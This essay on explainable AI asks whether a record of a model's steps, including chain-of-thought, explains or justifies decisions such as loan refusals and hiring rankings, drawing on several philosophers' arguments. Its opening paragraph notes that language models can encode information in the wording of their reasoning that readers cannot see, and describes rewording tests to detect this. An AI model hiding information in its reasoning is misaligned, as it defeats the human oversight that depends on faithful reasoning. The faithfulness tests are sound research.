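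Even when a step affects the answer, it may not do so through its apparent meaning. Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can encode information in the wording of their reasoning that human readers can't see. Researchers can check for this by rewording a step, as Tamera Lanham and colleagues did with whole explanations in 2023. If the answer changes when they alter the step's meaning but not when they only reword it, the step probably affected the answer through its meaning.

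A chain of thought that passes all these tests is still what Machamer and colleagues call a sketch, because it omits the calculations that led from each written step to the next. A sketch may be enough for an applicant if a language model has advised a bank to refuse her. If changing the written penalty from 3 points to 1 reverses the recommendation, she has learned one thing the recommendation depended on. Until someone makes that change, the sentence about the penalty is only a hypothesis about what led to the recommendation.

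## Does knowing how an output arose show whether it was justified?

People who ask a bank why it refused a loan often want to know whether the refusal was right. Zerilli thinks most research on explainable AI serves this purpose. But even a complete record of the steps doesn't show whether the refusal was right, because that also depends on facts outside the calculation, such as how often similar borrowers repay. Some philosophers therefore want institutions to justify their decisions instead of explaining their models. Several of their own examples suggest that justifying a decision sometimes requires some explanation of the model.

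### Causes and two kinds of reasons

Suppose a loan officer, rather than a network, refuses the applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €20,000. He has misread her file and believes she owes €40,000. He also slept badly, which has made him less generous than usual.

The bad night is a cause of the refusal, but he didn't count it against her. His motivating reason is the supposed debt of €40,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a motivating reason as one that a person takes to favour an action and that guides them in acting. A normative reason is one that favours the action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer. The supposed debt is not a normative reason, because the applicant doesn't owe that much. Her real debt of €20,000 may be a normative reason to refuse her, although he never considered it.

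A motivating reason can also be a poor one even when it rests on true beliefs. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result. His reason explains why he donated, and his plan would work. But his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk, so on balance he should not have donated.

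In the loan network, the value of h2 caused the refusal, since the bank would have granted the loan without it. The formulas don't show whether a debt above €10,000 is a good reason to refuse someone, because that depends on how far such debts reduce the chance of repayment and how much risk a bank should accept.

### Krishnan's case against interpretability

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), denies that machine learning has the kind of "black box problem" most people suppose. She objects that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. According to Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title, part of the trouble is that people do not say whether they want to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the justification for it.

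An account of an algorithm's inner workings does not necessarily justify its output. Krishnan writes that the causal process in a neural network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations". She compares such an account to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons are firing.

The example of two banks whose networks reach identical scores by different steps supports Krishnan's view. If an applicant's income and debt justify a refusal at one bank, they justify it equally at the other, whatever the hidden units do. The comparison with neurons is less apt for the loan network, because h1 and h2 stand for surplus income and excess debt, which a loan officer might well mention. Similarly, researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's medical advice to internal features for preeclampsia. A causal path can therefore lead to considerations that people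 can assess, and Krishnan's word "straightforwardly" is consistent with this. Someone must still judge whether those considerations justify the output.

Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to ends such as justification or non-discrimination. She says those who insist on it mistake one possible solution for the problem and so overlook other solutions, such as her suggestion of comparing groups to detect discrimination.

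This is good advice for a bank that makes thousands of decisions. It helps a single applicant less, because comparing groups can't show whether her ethnicity led to her own refusal. Knowing the steps that led to the decision may be the only way to find out. Krishnan does not rule this out, and she says she has not made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

### Does a model have reasons of its own?

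If a model had motivating reasons, an explanation could present them and people could judge whether they were good. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) defend this approach in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* with a hiring example. Herbert, a personnel manager, uses a system that ranks applicants. He would put April, a Black woman, among the top three because of her Yale grades, work experience and knowledge of a foreign language, but the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with exactly these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Unless Herbert learns what the system relied on, he can't compare its grounds with his own. Any choice he makes is then arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for it.

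They use "motivating reason" in a loose, functional sense. A piece of information is a system's reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, and the system need not be aware of anything. The information may be false, just as a person may eat spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects this way of speaking. He tests it against two families of theories about what a reason explanation is:

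- **Causal or dispositional theories** ground motivating reasons in states that cause an action or dispose someone to perform it. Such states must amount to taking something to favour the action, and Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could do that.
- **Interpretative theories** require the explanation to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision-maker thought it good. The decision-maker must also have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise.

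Graff concludes that neither black-box models nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions. A loan officer who refuses people with large debts can say why debts matter to him, perhaps because indebted customers often miss payments and the bank then loses money. For the loan network, SHAP can calculate that the applicant's debt contributed −5 points to her score, but neither SHAP nor the network gives a reason why debt should count against her at all. Graff therefore prefers to treat the results of XAI methods as causal explanations. He warns that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely too much on a model.

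Other philosophers take the opposite approach. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, suggested improving XAI by moving from causal explanations to explanations by reasons. In a talk listed in the programme of Utrecht University's 2026 workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, Eva Schmidt, one of Baum's co-authors, defended explanations that cite an AI system's practical reasons. She holds that they can faithfully describe what drives the outputs and are not just convenient fictions. An earlier abstract by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, starts the argument from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well.

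*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that gives each neuron a "reasons vector", which is used to calculate how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2. This doesn't answer Graff's objection, because a neuron's activity can support a proposition in the way that smoke is evidence of fire, without the neuron taking anything to favour that proposition.

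Much of this dispute is about how much the word "reason" implies. A causal explanation could be enough for Herbert. If he learned that April's strengths lowered her rank because similar people had left their jobs quickly, he could decide for himself whether those were good grounds for passing her over, without supposing that the system had judged them to be good. Baum and colleagues accept that other kinds of explanation could serve the same purpose if people interpret them properly, so Herbert seems to lose little if we adopt Graff's more cautious vocabulary.

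### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues agree that XAI methods fail to deliver motivating reasons, and they propose to stop looking for them. In their view, people can trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and its use is justifiable. Roughly, its use is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. They share the concern with reliability in Durán's reliabilism and add this ethical condition.

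They begin with two cases based loosely on real algorithms. In one, a model predicts from health records when a patient will die. An important ethical question is whether to tell the patient, since the news could disrupt the rest of her life. An account of how the model reached its prediction does not help answer that question. In the other, a model decides who receives scarce donor organs. People need to know whether the resulting distribution is morally satisfactory, which also takes moral argument.

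Babic and colleagues support the proposal by separating trust from understanding. People have trusted paracetamol for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding can also reduce trust. People would have less trust in a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs if they understood that, besides applying sensible criteria, it reduced the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth.

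They model justification on the appeal court. An appeal judge checks whether the reasons in the written judgment are sound. She doesn't investigate what influenced the trial judge, who may be biased toward prosecutors. Similarly, when a child throws a stone at a window, his parents want to hear why he thought this was acceptable, not how he bent down and picked up the stone.

To justify a patient's place in a kidney queue, a hospital would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life with those of other patients. It might also refuse to count race, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 patients. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the rest are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. They write that it is hard to see what could justify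 this, unless perhaps a random draw had decided the order. They leave open whether a justification should be based on the outcome, the procedure or both, and they want people rather than machines to provide it.

The random draw creates a difficulty for the proposal. The order of the queue is the same whether chance or race produced it, so nobody can tell whether the defence applies without knowing how the order came about. The same is true of another example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness overlooks illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict may depend on why the imbalance occurs, which is a question about what produced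 the outputs.

The red sports car example supports the same conclusion. It shows that understanding isn't sufficient for trust, but also that it is useful, because it can reveal a penalty of a tenth for a few drivers that would be easy to miss in the overall results. Even in the appeal court example, Babic and colleagues grant in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, although a bribed judge can write a flawless judgment.

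These cases show that a justification often relies on assumptions about how the outputs arose, and that someone has to check those assumptions. They don't show that every model needs a full explanation, since the main ethical question about the mortality prediction is separate from the calculation. Taylor (2023) also points out, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, that the moral motives for wanting explanations often seem to call for ones that are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems.

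### A double standard for machines?

Human decisions are opaque too. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues argued that people are often mistaken about their own motives and rationalise their decisions afterwards. They concluded that some proposals for regulating AI demand more transparency than necessary, because nobody asks a judge for a complete causal history of a decision. But in 2022 Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard, arguing that algorithms should sometimes be more transparent than people.

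The philosopher Cameron Buckner cites experiments on "choice blindness" to support the comparison. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

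Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, reports that when the researchers later showed the same pairs of faces again, the people they had tricked tended to pick the face they had defended rather than the one they had originally chosen. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found something similar with political opinions. When they misled participants about their own ratings of a policy statement, the resulting change of attitude could still be present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the opinion they supposedly held.

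Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she ignores inexperience in the next candidate, so she has a motive to act consistently with that reason. This makes her explanation a better guide to her later decisions, even if it was false when she gave it.

A tool like LIME has no such effect on the model it explains. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation tool cites age, which happens to correlate with ethnicity. The explanation remains wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas a person who cited age would tend to rely on age from then on. Developers could not easily make the explanation influence the model, because a simple explanation that controlled the complex model would limit the accuracy that made people want the complex model.

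This is a real difference between people and the systems Peters has in mind, but it helps little once someone has received a decision. The recruiter's later consistency does not make her explanation true for the first candidate. It doesn't make her reason good either, since a person can apply a bad reason consistently. Peters also infers from the rarity of public criticism that people mostly act as they say, but rejected candidates seldom see one another's files, so much inconsistency may go unnoticed. He acknowledges that, as far as he knows, no study has compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

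Peters's second argument is about where opaque judgements come from. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis without remembering her reasons, but her intuition may come from rules that she once learned consciously and that her profession had examined. A network usually finds its correlations without such scrutiny. Peters admits that training can also instil prejudices, so the origin of a doctor's intuition counts in its favour only if her training was sound.

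People don't need to know everything about how a decision arose before they trust it. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that it can be rational to trust a scientist who classifies data, even though nobody can guarantee that she considered only the relevant features.

### Language models that give their own reasons

Peters's argument is about a separate tool that explains a model from outside. A language model writes its own reasons and, unlike LIME's explanations, they become part of the input for whatever the model writes next, so they could shape later decisions. Suppose the model advises a bank to refuse one applicant because her debt exceeds €10,000. If the bank asks about another applicant in the same conversation, that stated reason can influence the new recommendation.

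But the influence normally ends with the conversation. If a bank starts a new conversation for each customer, a reason given in one case does not commit the model in the next unless the bank stores the reason and supplies it again, or training has made the model consistent. To test for this commitment, someone could take the reason given in one case, present new cases to which it also applies, and compare the recommendations within one conversation and across several.

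In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies a stricter standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that people take on commitments when they give reasons. They can lose their entitlement to a claim when it conflicts with something else they have said, and they are bound by how they repair or withdraw it. Muhammad uses a short answer by Claude Sonnet about banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends to ask whether a model takes on such commitments or only writes text that looks like reasons.

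Language models also complicate one part of Graff's argument, because they readily answer questions that SHAP can't, such as why debt should count against a borrower. But Graff required the answers to be accurate about the decision-maker, and written reasoning can leave out factors that determined the result. In his 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff goes further and argues that no current AI system has moral reasons, because none shares the human "form of life".

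Even while this question is unsettled, a bank can adopt the reason its model produced as the bank's own rule, check later decisions against it, and answer for any that deviate. Peters limits his argument to comparing a single person with a single system, so it does not count against this arrangement. The bank would be making the commitment, so customers could hold the bank to it whether or not the model can commit itself to anything.

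### What the steps can reveal

A record of the steps can show that a decision lacked the support it seemed to have, for example by exposing a forbidden factor, though it can't justify a decision by itself. If Herbert learns that the system used April's race, he knows that following its advice would be discrimination. If he learns that it relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he may recognise that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He can then check how the system rated similar candidates. Baum and colleagues note that this depends on his background knowledge, since someone who had never heard of biased models might see only a harmless list.

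An error in the data, such as an overstated debt, is easier to spot because the trace begins there. Such an error can make the refusal a mistake by the bank's own standard, even if all the arithmetic is correct.

Learning that an output relied on an irrelevant cue undermines it in another way, by showing that it was poorly supported even if it was correct. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them must often have been right. Someone who discovers that it relied on snow has reason to distrust the label "wolf", but the animal may still be a wolf. Similarly, an applicant who shows that a bank refused her on a bad ground has shown that the bank should decide again, but it may find a good ground for refusing her the second time.

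Finding no such fault in the record proves less than finding one. Gender and ethnicity don't appear in the loan network's trace, but income and debt may be correlated with both. The trace also doesn't show that 3 points is a fair penalty. The bank would have to defend that figure with other evidence, such as its records of who repaid.

Once the bank has defended its rule, however, the trace shows whether the bank followed it in a given case. The bank followed the rule for the applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €20,000, but not for the woman whom the computer turned down because of a rounding error, so no argument for the rule could justify refusing her.
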